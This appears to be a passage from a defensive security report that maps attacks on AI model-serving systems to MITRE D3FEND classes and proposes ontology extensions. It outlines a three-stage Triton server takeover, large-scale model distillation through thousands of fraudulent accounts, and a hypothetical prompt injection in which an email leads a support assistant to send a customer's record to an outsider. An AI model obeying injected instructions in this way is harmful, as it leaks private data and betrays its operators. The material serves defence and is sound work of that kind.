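A request first reaches a gateway, a server between the internet and the machines that run models. The gateway checks the caller's API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. It also counts usage against a quota and forwards the request to a machine with spare capacity. There the inference server, a program such as NVIDIA's Triton, splits the text into tokens, short pieces that the model handles as numbers. It groups requests from several customers to keep the GPUs busy, and runs the model. Some developers also run a classifier, a smaller model that looks for forbidden content, on the request or the answer. The logs may record only the account, the time and the number of tokens, or they may include whole conversations.

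Many endpoints also connect the model to tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function, such as a web search, and gives its arguments. A separate program reads the call, runs the function with its own credentials and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the longer conversation and may repeat this cycle dozens of times before it answers.

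MITRE's list of artifact classes from August 2026 fits these parts as follows:

| Part | Closest D3FEND class | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Reverse Proxy Server | Broad |
| Service that checks API keys | Authentication Service | Exact |
| API key | Credential | Broad |
| Customer's account | User Account | Exact |
| Inference server | Web Application Server | Broad |
| Loaded model | None | Absent |
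| Request log | Log | Broad |
| Tool that the model reaches over the web | Web API Resource | Broad |

D3FEND can represent an inference endpoint as a web application, but it has no class for the running model that turns one text into another.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guides to software security, uses the name *Input threats* for attacks that rely on crafted inputs to a deployed AI system. Its examples include prompt injection, model exfiltration and the exhaustion of computing resources. An attack on Triton also arrives as a request, so a better way to distinguish it from an input threat is to ask whether correct software would stop it. Patching a flaw in Triton stops attacks that exploit that flaw, but no patch stops a customer from copying a model through its answers, because the server is working as intended.

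### A takeover of the Triton server

Triton is open-source and can run models from several frameworks. It passes each model to a backend, a component written for one framework. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (August 2025) describes a chain of three flaws, starting in the Python backend, that could let an attacker with no account take over the server.

The Python backend uses two processes. One receives the request, and the other loads the model and runs its code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region of main memory that a program can open if it knows the region's name. In outline, the attack had three stages:

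1. An oversized request caused an error, and the error message gave the caller the name of the backend's private region.
2. Triton lets clients pass data through shared memory of their own, which saves time. It didn't check who owned a region, so it would accept the private one.
3. The attacker could then read and change the backend's internal data with ordinary requests, and work from there towards running code on the server.

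A developer who ranked these flaws one at a time might have left the error message for later, since a leaked name does no damage by itself. D3FEND also links from each weakness separately, so an engineer who looked up the weaknesses behind the error message and the missing check would not see from either list that the two combine.

Wiz lists model theft, exposure of customer data, manipulated answers and a foothold in the network as possible results. NVIDIA released the fix on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the flaws. Both the server and the Python backend need version 25.07. Other backends depend on the Python backend, so a developer who serves no Python models may still run the vulnerable code.

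Other researchers found more flaws in Triton. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) reports two that could let a remote attacker crash the service, each with a severity score of 9.8. Automated tools had flagged the code, but manual analysis was needed to show that an attacker could exploit it. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes another, from a hacking contest, that an attacker can exploit without logging in and combine with other flaws to run code as root. After this many discoveries in one summer, a developer should assume that more flaws remain and favour defences that work against unknown ones.

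### Server defences that carry over

MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018, last revised in May 2026), ATT&CK technique T1190, fits this kind of attack on a Triton server that accepts connections from the internet. Its listed platforms include containers and Linux. If only the gateway can reach Triton, an attacker has to start from a machine inside the network, and Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) fits better.

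On site version 0.26.1, D3FEND's page for ATT&CK technique T1190, MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, has a graph of inferred relationships. ATLAS has a technique with the same name, AML.T0049, but MITRE's page for it, also titled *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, lists no artifacts. Stolen session cookies have the same gap. A developer who starts from ATLAS should therefore look up the ATT&CK technique instead. MITRE's *D3FEND Ontology Resources* offers the inferred relationships as data files, so a team can save the T1190 list from the release it used.

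MITRE also maps ATT&CK's mitigations to D3FEND techniques. ATT&CK's recommended mitigations for T1190 include Application Isolation and Sandboxing (M1048) and Exploit Protection (M1050), which map to techniques that include the seven below. The ratings are for a Triton server on Linux.

| Technique | From | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound Traffic Filtering (D3-ITF) | M1050 | Useful | Lets only the gateway connect to Triton |
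| Hardware-based Process Isolation (D3-HBPI) | M1048 | Useful | A virtual machine keeps the attacker away from other services |
| System Call Filtering (D3-SCF) | M1048 | Useful | Can stop a hijacked server from starting other programs |
| Application Hardening (D3-AH) | M1050 | Generic | Names a whole group of techniques |
| Shadow Stack Comparisons (D3-SSC) | M1050 | Generic | Catches one way to redirect a program, but not altered data |
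| Dynamic Analysis (D3-DA) | M1048 | Irrelevant | The attacker sends a request, not a suspicious program |
| Exception Handler Pointer Validation (D3-EHPV) | M1050 | Irrelevant | Mainly protects a Windows mechanism |

The first three apply unchanged because an inference server is a network program like any other. Dynamic Analysis is on the list because "sandboxing" can also mean running suspicious software to study it, as MITRE notes beside the entry.

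Of the three useful techniques, filtering needs the most care. MITRE's *Inbound Traffic Filtering*, in a copy from January 2026, gives limits on IP ranges and blocked ports as examples, and notes that protocols on unusual ports may bypass a filter. Triton accepts requests over HTTP and gRPC, usually on separate ports, so the rule has to cover both. The rule also can't separate harmful requests from legitimate ones when both arrive through the gateway. The developer should therefore set the gateway to forward ordinary inference requests and refuse outside callers access to Triton's management and shared-memory functions. This should have stopped the caller in the Wiz attack from using the leaked name.

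Software Update (D3-SU) is the obvious addition, but it couldn't help during the 81 days before the fix. Running Triton under an account with few permissions (D3-UAP) limits what a hijacked server can do to its host. None of these controls protects the model the server is running, because the server must be able to use it.

ATT&CK's detection advice partly applies to inference endpoints. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2025) recommends correlating strange requests, a rise in errors, a server process that starts a shell or loads unusual modules, and an outbound connection. An inference server's normal behaviour is narrow enough for the last two signs to stand out, as long as the models don't use tools on the same machine. But an attacker who only wants to alter the model's answers doesn't need to start a shell or make an outbound connection.

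### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many prompts to the stronger model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with someone else's model and gain some of its abilities without access to the weight files.

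ATLAS technique AML.T0024, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, covers both model extraction and attacks that recover private information about a model's training data. On 23 August 2026, D3FEND's page for the technique listed no digital artifacts. MITRE had extended the site's inference views to ATLAS in July 2026 (site version 0.24.0), so only the restrictions linking the technique to artifacts were missing.

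Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the scale of one disclosed case. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers to train another model |
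| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic can count exchanges and accounts directly, so those figures are more reliable than the attribution. It cites IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, what industry partners saw on their own platforms as evidence for the attribution, but it hasn't published the underlying data. Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* attributes the claims to Anthropic and doesn't independently confirm them.

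A cap on outbound data slows the theft of a checkpoint but doesn't help here. If each answer averaged 8 KB of text (an assumed figure), 16 million answers would total 128 GB, about a sixteenth of a 2 TB checkpoint. The developer also can't throttle the endpoint like other connections, because it has to send answers to customers.

### Why each request looks legitimate

Each request in such a campaign carries a valid key and asks for something an honest customer might want. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete reasoning. The warning sign was that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all targeting the same narrow ability.

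The number of requests per account doesn't reveal the campaign either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, or 22 a day over a month, which a programmer using a coding assistant can easily exceed. Some accounts will have sent far more, but the operators of these networks can choose how to distribute requests among accounts. They also mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

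D3FEND has several techniques for spotting unusual users, accounts and traffic. The ones below come closest, judged by their general purpose in the August 2026 catalogue:

| Technique | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| User Behavior Analysis (D3-UBA) | An account whose habits change suddenly | A new account with no history |
| Resource Access Pattern Analysis (D3-RAPA) | An account that uses only one ability of the model | Honest customers who do the same |
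| Web Session Activity Analysis (D3-WSAA) | One prompt template repeated in a session | The same template across hundreds of accounts |
| User Data Transfer Analysis (D3-UDTA) | An account that collects very many answers | An account with average use |
| Inbound Session Volume Analysis (D3-ISVA) | A flood of connections from one source | Traffic through proxies and cloud platforms |
| Authentication Event Thresholding (D3-ANET) | Odd patterns of logins | Steady use of a valid key |
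| Account Locking (D3-AL) | Nothing, but it stops an account after detection | The account that replaces it |

The relevant D3FEND techniques mostly examine one user, session or source at a time, but a detector has to compare accounts to see the similarities that reveal a distillation campaign. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. D3FEND's User Group class covers groups that an administrator sets up, and D3FEND has no obvious class for accounts that secretly act for one customer.

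Blocking or limiting individual accounts also fails when an attacker controls many of them. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as they were banned. If the developer allowed each account 1,000 exchanges a day, that network could make 20 million in a day, more than the three campaigns together. Holding it to 16 million a year would mean limiting each account to about two exchanges a day, which no honest customer would accept.

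The account defences that D3FEND links to an attack would not have stopped the distillers. MITRE's data connects Agent Authentication to Valid Accounts (T1078) because that attack `uses` some User Account. Stronger authentication stops a thief from using another customer's key, but the distillers used accounts that they or their suppliers had opened, so they would have passed any login check.

Some of Anthropic's measures against distillation go beyond the D3FEND catalogue. Anthropic says it built classifiers for distillation patterns and tools that find coordinated activity across many accounts, both of which could be classed as User Behavior Analysis. It shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers, and the IP addresses among them could be used for IP Reputation Analysis (D3-IPRA). It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and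 start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. D3FEND has techniques for checking that a caller controls an account, but no named technique for verifying a customer's identity before an account opens. Anthropic is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers, and the August catalogue has no entry for that.

Comparing accounts requires logs, but many customers want the developer to keep as little of their text as possible. As a compromise, the developer can delete the text of each prompt and keep a short numerical summary, which software can use to spot near-copies. This works less well when the distiller rewrites every prompt. The comparison can also flag legitimate users, since students with the same assignment or employees who share a prompt template really are coordinated. A developer that automatically bans whole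 clusters of accounts will sometimes cut off a paying customer, so a person should review large cases.

Detection also needs to be fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A weekly review of accounts would have allowed days of exchanges with that model.

### Text that the model takes as an instruction

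Distillation passes through accounts and network traffic, which D3FEND has classes for, but prompt injection can happen without leaving a trace in either. The attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction, and the model does something its developer or user didn't want.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message, web pages and tool results as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but the model only tends to follow those marks, and no separate component enforces them.

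ATLAS lists LLM Prompt Injection as AML.T0051, with three variants. In the *Direct* variant, the attacker is a user who types the text. In the *Indirect* variant, the text arrives through other data that the model takes in, such as a website or a database. In the *Triggered* variant, the text takes effect after a user's action or some other event, and it often targets AI agents, which are systems in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. Neither the parent technique's page nor any of the variants' pages lists artifacts. MITRE notes on the parent page that the effects can last through an interactive session, so one malicious document can influence later answers in that session.

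Suppose an assistant reads a company's support email, looks up customer records and sends replies. An outsider sends an email containing an instruction for the assistant. If the assistant obeys, it may send somebody else's record to the outsider. The outsider has no account on the endpoint, exploits no programming error and connects only to an ordinary mail server. The request that reaches the endpoint comes from the company's own software and carries the company's valid key.

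### Whether D3FEND has a prompt, an output or a tool call

The August 2026 list has no class named for any of the three. The nearest general ones are:

| Object | Closest D3FEND class | Match | What the class leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Digital Text | Broad | Who wrote each part, and whether the model should obey it |
| Model output | Digital Text | Broad | That a program may act on it |
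| Tool call | Remote Procedure Call | Broad | That a model composed it, perhaps from a stranger's text |

User Input Function refers to the code that receives an input, so it does not represent the prompt itself. Content Policy, also on the list, could represent the rules of a prompt filter but not the text that the filter reads.

D3FEND's content techniques are written mainly for files, though some of their wording is broad enough to cover a prompt. MITRE added them for the document-cleaning method that also describes the conversion of a pickle checkpoint. *Content Validation* checks that content complies with a policy, which is a fair summary of what a classifier does in front of a model, and *Content Modification* changes content that doesn't comply. Both belong to *Content Filtering*, whose purpose MITRE defines as analysing an input file and producing a clean version. Six of that group's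 14 entries have "File" in their names, and its related attacks, as of ontology 1.6.0, include neither prompt injection nor T1190.

File cleaning works because a file format marks which parts are active, such as a document's macros, but text in a prompt has no such marks. "Send the invoice to the new address" is an ordinary sentence in a business email and also an instruction that an assistant could follow. Whether it is harmful depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, which can't be determined from the words alone.

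One content technique, MITRE's *Content Excision*, partly applies here. It removes specific parts of content that are malicious, unnecessary or against policy. A program that prepares web pages for a model can remove comments, text too small to read and characters that don't display, so that the model receives only what a person would see. This removes hidden instructions but not visible ones.

A classifier can look for visible prompt injections, but it will miss some. If it catches 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure, which usually improves the attacker's chances. Content Validation (D3-CV) would describe this classifier and a program that checks the first few bytes of an image file equally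 well, so a buyer who sees D3-CV on a vendor's list has to ask which one the product contains.

D3FEND is more helpful once the model's output reaches a tool. A tool call that searches a database becomes a Database Query, and one that runs a program becomes a Shell Command. D3FEND has classes for both. For the support assistant, three techniques from the catalogue limit the damage whether or not anybody notices the injected sentence:

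- User Account Permissions (D3-UAP) can restrict each lookup to the record of the customer whose email the assistant is answering.
- Outbound Traffic Filtering (D3-OTF) can stop the assistant's tools from contacting any server outside a short list.
- Application Configuration Hardening (D3-ACH) can remove tools that the assistant doesn't need for support work.

A fourth control is to have a person approve risky actions, such as sending a record to a new address. The closest D3FEND entry is Access Mediation (D3-AMED), though its name suggests a check on who is making the request, and here the assistant has permission but is acting for the wrong reason.

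### Is a prompt just application input?

D3FEND arguably needs nothing new to cover prompts, which already fit MITRE's definition of a digital artifact. The ontology's designers chose broad classes on purpose, as they did with Kernel, and a separate class for every new kind of application would be a burden to maintain. SQL injection poses the same problem. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program passes it to the database as a command. D3FEND handles that with general classes such as Database Query. The most dependable controls on the support assistant are also ordinary ones that act on accounts, network traffic and configuration.

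If SQL injection and prompt injection both map to a general class for application input, a query returns the same defences for both, without showing that checking the text works much better against SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection almost completely with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. Language models have no equally reliable separation.

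D3FEND's general classes are good enough for choosing defences that limit what a model can do after a prompt injection, but too coarse for choosing defences that act on the text. For those, an engineer needs to know which parts of the text came from someone the developer trusts, and D3FEND doesn't distinguish text by its author. Adding a Prompt class would help only a little, because it would include both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email.

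### Scorecard

| Attack on the endpoint | Artifact class used | Defences returned | Useful | What D3FEND can't express | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the server (T1190), through two ATT&CK mitigations | None, as the crosswalk links mitigations directly | At least 7 | 3 | Several minor flaws that combine | Preview site |
| The same takeover under ATLAS (AML.T0049) | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing extra, as T1190 has links | Ontology 1.3.0 or later |
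| Model extraction (AML.T0024) | None | 0 | 0 | Many accounts that act for one customer | August 2026 |
| Prompt injection (AML.T0051 and its three variants) | None | 0 | 0 | Who wrote each part of a text | Ontology 1.3.0 or later |

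## Machine-learning artifacts missing from D3FEND and how they could be added

The four scorecards cover 15 attacks and weaknesses, and D3FEND returns no defences for ten of them. The table below lists all 15 with the main reason for each result. The figures are for the versions and dates given in the scorecards, the earliest of which is January 2025.

| System | Attack or weakness | Defences returned | Useful | Gap |
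|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint store | Theft (T1530) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact |
| Checkpoint store | Tampering (T1565.001) | 8 | 4 | Class too general |
| Checkpoint store | Malicious model file (AML.T0112.001) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact |
| GPU node | Container escape (T1611, AML.T0105) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact |
| GPU node | Bit flips in GPU memory | 0 | 0 | Class too general, and no ATT&CK technique |
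| GPU node | Tampering with GPU firmware | 0 | 0 | Class without an attack |
| Scheduler | Hostile job (T1053.007) | 16 | 4 | Class too general |
| Scheduler | New container (T1610) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact |
| Scheduler | Container credentials (T1552.007) | 9 | 5 | Class too general |
| Scheduler | Theft of computing (T1496) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact |
| Scheduler | Missing authentication (CWE-306) | Some | Not rated | Class without an attack |
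| Endpoint | Server takeover (T1190) | At least 7 | 3 | None of these |
| Endpoint | The same takeover under ATLAS (AML.T0049) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact |
| Endpoint | Model extraction (AML.T0024) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact, and no class for a running model |
| Endpoint | Prompt injection (AML.T0051) | 0 | 0 | Attack without an artifact, and class too general |

The repair depends on the gap. If D3FEND has no class for an object, such as a running model, someone has to define one. If the existing class is too general, someone has to add a narrower subclass and connect techniques to it. If a class has no attack linked to it, or an attack has no artifact, someone has to add a restriction, the statement that ties a technique to an artifact.

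Eight of the ten empty results come from attacks that aren't linked to any artifact, and D3FEND already has a suitable class for six of those eight. For example, theft from a bucket could be linked to Cloud Storage, and creation of a new container to Container Image. Writing the restrictions that make these links is much less work than designing new classes. Only model extraction and prompt injection also need new artifact classes.

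Of the 40 defences in the four other lists that could be rated, 16 are useful. Narrower classes would help, since many of the unhelpful defences fit the general class but not the particular object.

### What the artifact list leaves out

MITRE's index of the D3FEND site, in a copy dated 22 June 2026, lists a page for every artifact class. It lists no page for a model, model weights, a checkpoint, a training dataset or a prompt.

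Some machine-learning terms, including GPT, BERT and Reinforcement Learning, appear in the index as analytic techniques. MITRE added that part of D3FEND in October 2023 to describe how security products analyse data. An engineer can therefore use D3FEND to record that a phishing filter relies on the language model BERT, but has no class for the file of BERT weights that an attacker might replace. Making a new model class a subclass of GPT would be a mistake, because the new class would then describe a method of analysis. A reasoner, software that draws logical conclusions from an ontology, might also reject it, because version 1.4.0 declared D3FEND's core classes disjoint, so nothing can belong to two of them.

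MITRE includes narrow classes in D3FEND. The June index has separate entries for the Linux system calls `clone` and `clone3`, for barcode scanners and for atomic clocks. The machine-learning classes are probably missing because MITRE has been paid to work on other fields.

D3FEND has general classes for files and memory, but a running model is harder to classify. On the host it appears as one or more processes, with its weights spread over the memory of many GPUs. An attacker who extracts the model through its answers doesn't need access to either. This attack targets the relation between the model's inputs and outputs. D3FEND's definition of a digital artifact can probably be stretched to cover this, but MITRE would have to decide what counts as one model when a developer runs 200 copies.

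### The ATLAS import

D3FEND first imported ATLAS in version 1.3.0, using ATLAS v5.1.1, and moved to ATLAS v2026.06 with version 1.5.0 in July 2026. The import covers techniques and tactics, which are the attacker's broad goals. The D3FEND entry for one tactic, MITRE's *Exfiltration*, consists of a name, a definition and a link to the ATLAS site.

The import made ATLAS techniques searchable in D3FEND but did not connect them to defences, at least on the pages checked. All 23 ATLAS technique pages checked have the same notice that the technique has no artifacts "(yet)". The copies of these pages have different dates, and the newest, MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, is from 22 September 2026, three weeks after ontology 1.6.0 came out. ATLAS numbers its techniques up to at least AML.T0112 and has many sub-techniques, so the unchecked pages may have artifacts.

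Ten of the 23 techniques came up in the sections on checkpoint stores, GPU nodes, schedulers and endpoints. The other 13 need different kinds of work.

Some of MITRE's techniques describe conventional attacks for which D3FEND already has classes. *Exploitation for Credential Access* and *Exploitation for Defense Evasion* are about programming errors in a program, service or operating system kernel, and neither definition mentions AI. *Discover AI Artifacts* covers attackers who search a company's private systems for container registries, software repositories and collections of models. D3FEND has a Software Repository class, so MITRE could map at least that part now.

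Other attack techniques concern objects that D3FEND lacks. In *Model*, a type of supply chain attack, the victim downloads a compromised model and trains it further on their own data. *Discover AI Model Ontology* covers attackers who work out the set of answers a model can give, such as the types of object an image classifier recognises. ("Ontology" has a different meaning here than in D3FEND.) *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* describes a prompt that spreads to other models by making a language model repeat the prompt in its output. Mapping that attack would require classes for prompts and outputs, and a way to express that one model's output can become another's prompt. *LLM Data Leakage* is broader still, because the leaked information may come from the training data, a connected data source or another user.

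In a third group, only part of the attack fits an existing class. An attacker can carry out *Extract LLM System Prompt* by talking to the model or by reading a configuration file, and D3FEND has a class only for the file. The same goes for *System Prompt*, which covers attackers who learn a model's instructions to get around its guardrails. *Machine Compromise* can target either an AI agent on the victim's machine or an AI file containing malware, and the file is easier to map.

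D3FEND may be right to list no defences against *LLM Prompt Crafting*. An attacker can write and refine a prompt on their own copy of a model, so the work may never touch the victim's systems. D3FEND can list defences against the later injection, but few defences act on an attacker's private experiments.

The import has little effect because D3FEND's inference starts from an attack's restrictions, and these ATLAS techniques have none. Even if MITRE added more defences for language models, the 23 pages would stay empty until someone described what the attacks touch.

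The software can already handle the missing statements. According to MITRE, version 1.4.0 (March 2026) extended the build step that processes restrictions on attacks to include ATLAS techniques.

### Borrowing defences through ATT&CK

Until ATLAS techniques have artifacts of their own, a developer can borrow some from ATT&CK. Many entries in the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020; version 2026.07 when last checked), have an `attack-reference` field with the identifier of an ATT&CK counterpart. All 16 ATLAS tactics have one except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which have no equivalent in ordinary attacks. D3FEND's entry for the Exfiltration tactic omits the reference, so the developer has to begin with the ATLAS file.

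The method works for Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), which D3FEND lists without artifacts:

1. MITRE's ATLAS data, as the site insidejob republishes it, gives T1190 as the ATT&CK counterpart.
2. D3FEND's page for T1190 has inferred relationships.
3. The developer takes the defences on that page as candidates against AML.T0049.

The borrowing is sound because the two entries describe the same act. D3FEND's definition of the ATLAS technique refers to a weakness in an "Internet-facing computer or program", and its definition of the ATT&CK technique to one in an "Internet-facing host or system". Every case of one is a case of the other. An engineer can write this into a private copy of the ontology as one line of Turtle, a plain-text format for ontologies:

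```
d3f:AML.T0049 rdfs:subClassOf d3f:T1190 .
```

A reasoner then passes T1190's restrictions down to AML.T0049. The earlier password-guessing query would miss them because its first pattern matches only restrictions written directly on the attack. Changing `rdfs:subClassOf` to `rdfs:subClassOf+` in that pattern fixes this, since the plus sign makes it follow one or more subclass links.

The method can't start for prompt injection because insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, which marks AML.T0051 as seen in real attacks, shows no ATT&CK counterpart for it. An engineer could assign T1190 by hand, since the text arrives at a public service. But not every prompt injection exploits a public-facing application, as the email to the support assistant shows. The defences borrowed from T1190 would protect the server but wouldn't change how the model interprets the text.

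A counterpart is also useful only if it has artifacts of its own. Escape to Host is in both catalogues, but D3FEND's pages for both versions are empty.

Existing ATLAS references to ATT&CK need checking. The ATLAS technique for attackers who read a victim's research, and its sub-techniques for pre-print repositories and technical blogs, all refer to ATT&CK's T1596, Search Open Technical Databases. T1596 is mainly about records such as domain registrations and internet scans, so anything inherited from it would concern the wrong objects. The third sub-technique, on journals and conferences, has no reference, although it describes much the same activity. The reference field holds an identifier and a web link but doesn't record whether the two techniques are identical, overlapping or only similar, so a script that turned every reference into a subclass statement would introduce errors. For a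 few dozen techniques, an engineer can read both definitions and decide.

### How MITRE extended D3FEND to factories and spacecraft

MITRE has extended D3FEND to two fields that its original classes fitted poorly, and an extension for AI would probably follow the same pattern. One covers operational technology (OT), the controllers, sensors and motors that run physical processes in places such as factories and water systems. The other covers spacecraft and the ground systems that communicate with them.

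| | D3FEND for OT | D3FEND for Space |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| Funding | The US Under Secretary of War's Cyber Warfare Directorate, and the NSA | The US Space Force's 6th Sustainment Squadron |
| New defences | 17 | 3 |
| New artifacts and events | 37 listed entries, two of which have 45 subclasses each | 51 artifacts and 24 events |
| Attack catalogue | ATT&CK for ICS (industrial control systems) | SPARTA, in part |

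MITRE's *D3FEND for OT* and *D3FEND for Space* describe the contents, and MITRE (2025) describes the OT funding, which came from the Cyber Warfare Directorate in the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment.

Both extensions added more artifacts than countermeasures. The space extension has 51 new artifacts and three new countermeasures, one of which is Radiation Hardening. The OT list of 17 leaves out the new links that MITRE drew between existing countermeasures and the new artifacts. Many general countermeasures apply to an artifact once it has its own class. The same should be true of checkpoints, which mostly need protections that other valuable files already have.

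MITRE's stated design principle is to model attacks and defences "through precise artifacts, not broad subsystem labels". By that standard, a single "AI System" class would be a poor start, because it would connect every attack on AI to every defence for AI, including defences that protect a different component from the one attacked.

MITRE says that neither extension is a separate ontology, a complete model of its field, a compliance checklist, a product catalogue or a configuration guide, and that the OT extension doesn't replace existing OT security standards. An AI extension would presumably have the same limits, so a developer couldn't treat its list of defences as a standard to meet.

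Importing a catalogue into D3FEND and mapping its techniques to artifacts are separate jobs. ATT&CK for ICS, SPARTA and ATLAS all entered D3FEND in version 1.3.0. MITRE added SPARTA mappings in each of the next three releases, and in July 2026, seven months after the import, it added mappings for ICS techniques in the range T0800 to T0895. For ATLAS, the change log records an update to a newer version and a change to the build step, but no mappings to artifacts. The two catalogues that MITRE mapped belong to fields with a named sponsor, which suggests that the delay in mapping ATLAS is due to limited money and staff as much as to technical difficulty.

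MITRE's change log, with its latest entry dated 23 September 2026, does not announce an AI domain. If MITRE added one, its classes would go into the main ontology. MITRE's *D3FEND Domain Focused Content* explains that every domain extends a single shared model because the fields have more similarities than differences. This suits AI infrastructure well, since a checkpoint theft passes through cloud accounts, storage and networks that D3FEND already describes.

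A developer who needs the classes sooner can write them privately. The site's diagram editor has supported ontology extensions since July 2026. In September, MITRE fixed the editor so that it keeps attack classes from outside D3FEND when it exports a diagram as Turtle.

### A small extension for checkpoints

The example below adds one artifact, one defence and one link to an attack. The prefix `d3f:` marks entries already in D3FEND, and `ex:` marks the new ones.

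```
# 1. The artifact
ex:ModelCheckpoint
    a owl:Class ;
    rdfs:label "Model Checkpoint" ;
    rdfs:comment "A saved copy of a model's weights." ;
    rdfs:subClassOf d3f:File .
```

# 2. The attack
d3f:AML.T0018
    rdfs:subClassOf [
        a owl:Restriction ;
        owl:onProperty d3f:may-modify ;
        owl:someValuesFrom ex:ModelCheckpoint
    ] .

# 3. The defence
ex:CheckpointSignatureCheck
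    a owl:Class ;
    rdfs:label "Checkpoint Signature Check" ;
    rdfs:subClassOf d3f:FileIntegrityMonitoring , [
        a owl:Restriction ;
        owl:onProperty d3f:analyzes ;
        owl:someValuesFrom ex:ModelCheckpoint
    ] .
```

The attack is MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* (AML.T0018), one of the 23 empty entries. It covers an attacker who changes a model's weights, alters its architecture or embeds malware that runs when the model loads. The defence is to check signed hashes, as described for checkpoint stores.

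The new link follows in three steps:

1. Manipulate AI Model `may-modify` some Model Checkpoint.
2. Checkpoint Signature Check `analyzes` some Model Checkpoint.
3. Both restrictions end at the same class, so the query lists the check against the attack.

Because Model Checkpoint is a subclass of File, the query also returns the existing defences for File. If MITRE still lists the same eight defences against Stored Data Manipulation as it did in 2025, the query for Manipulate AI Model will return nine defences instead of none. Five of the nine would be useful, namely the new defence and the four already rated as useful for a checkpoint.

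The verb `may-modify` fits the attack's restriction better than `modifies`, because a restriction applies to every case of the technique. Using `modifies` would mean that every manipulation of a model changes a checkpoint, but an attacker can change the architecture in a separate Python file, or flip bits in GPU memory without changing the stored copy. That verb would be accurate for a narrower attack entry that covered only changes to stored weights.

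The extension works less well for queries that start from the attack technique. Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) `modifies` some File, and a query that starts there moves up the class hierarchy from File, so it never reaches Model Checkpoint or the restriction that ties the new check to it. Adding a restriction that T1565.001 modifies checkpoints would be wrong, because most data manipulation doesn't involve models.

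A reasoner would find the link. If the check analyzes some checkpoint, and every checkpoint is a file, then the check analyzes some file:

```
D  analyzes  some ModelCheckpoint
ModelCheckpoint  is a subclass of  File
---------------------------------------
D  analyzes  some File
```

The conclusion is logically valid but not always useful, since it would also list the checkpoint check as a defense against an attack on a spreadsheet. Two tools that use the same ontology can return different lists if only one of them runs a reasoner before the query. A developer comparing results from two tools should first check whether each one ran a reasoner.

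The example has no effect on theft. The restriction missing from Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) would be a separate statement:

```
d3f:T1530 rdfs:subClassOf [
    a owl:Restriction ;
    owl:onProperty d3f:accesses ;
    owl:someValuesFrom d3f:CloudStorage
] .
```

Linking T1530 to Model Checkpoint would be the same kind of error, because the technique covers theft of any data from cloud storage.

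### When a narrow class is worth adding

Narrow classes can make extensions harder to maintain. D3FEND version 1.3.0 renamed Remote Control Command to Telecommand, and version 1.6.0, less than nine months later, changed Telecommand to Wireless Command. An extension that depended on the original class would have needed two repairs. Version 1.3.0 also retired several classes for radio equipment and removed redundant ones for cables. Machine-learning software changes at least as quickly, so a class named after this year's file format could be obsolete within a few releases.

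General classes last longer than narrow ones. A query on a narrow class loses no results, because it also searches the parent classes. But narrow classes need more upkeep, and defences become harder to find when someone attaches them too low in the hierarchy.

A sensible test is whether some attack or defence applies to the narrow class but not to its parent. If none does, the new class returns exactly the same list as the old one, and an engineer gains only a more specific name. Applied to machine-learning objects, the test gives mixed results:

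| Candidate class | Parent | What is true of it but not of the parent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Checkpoint | File | Should never change once complete, so any edit is suspicious | Add |
| Pickled Checkpoint | Model Checkpoint | Can run code when a program loads it | Add |
| GPU Memory | RAM | The host's memory protections don't control it | Add |
| Training Dataset | File | Altered examples can change any model trained on it | Add |
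| Untrusted Prompt Text | Digital Text | A model may obey it | Add, but hard to define |
| Serving copy of a checkpoint | Model Checkpoint | Only that it lacks the optimizer's state | Reuse the parent |
| Inference Server | Web Application Server | Nothing that changes the choice of defences | Reuse the parent |

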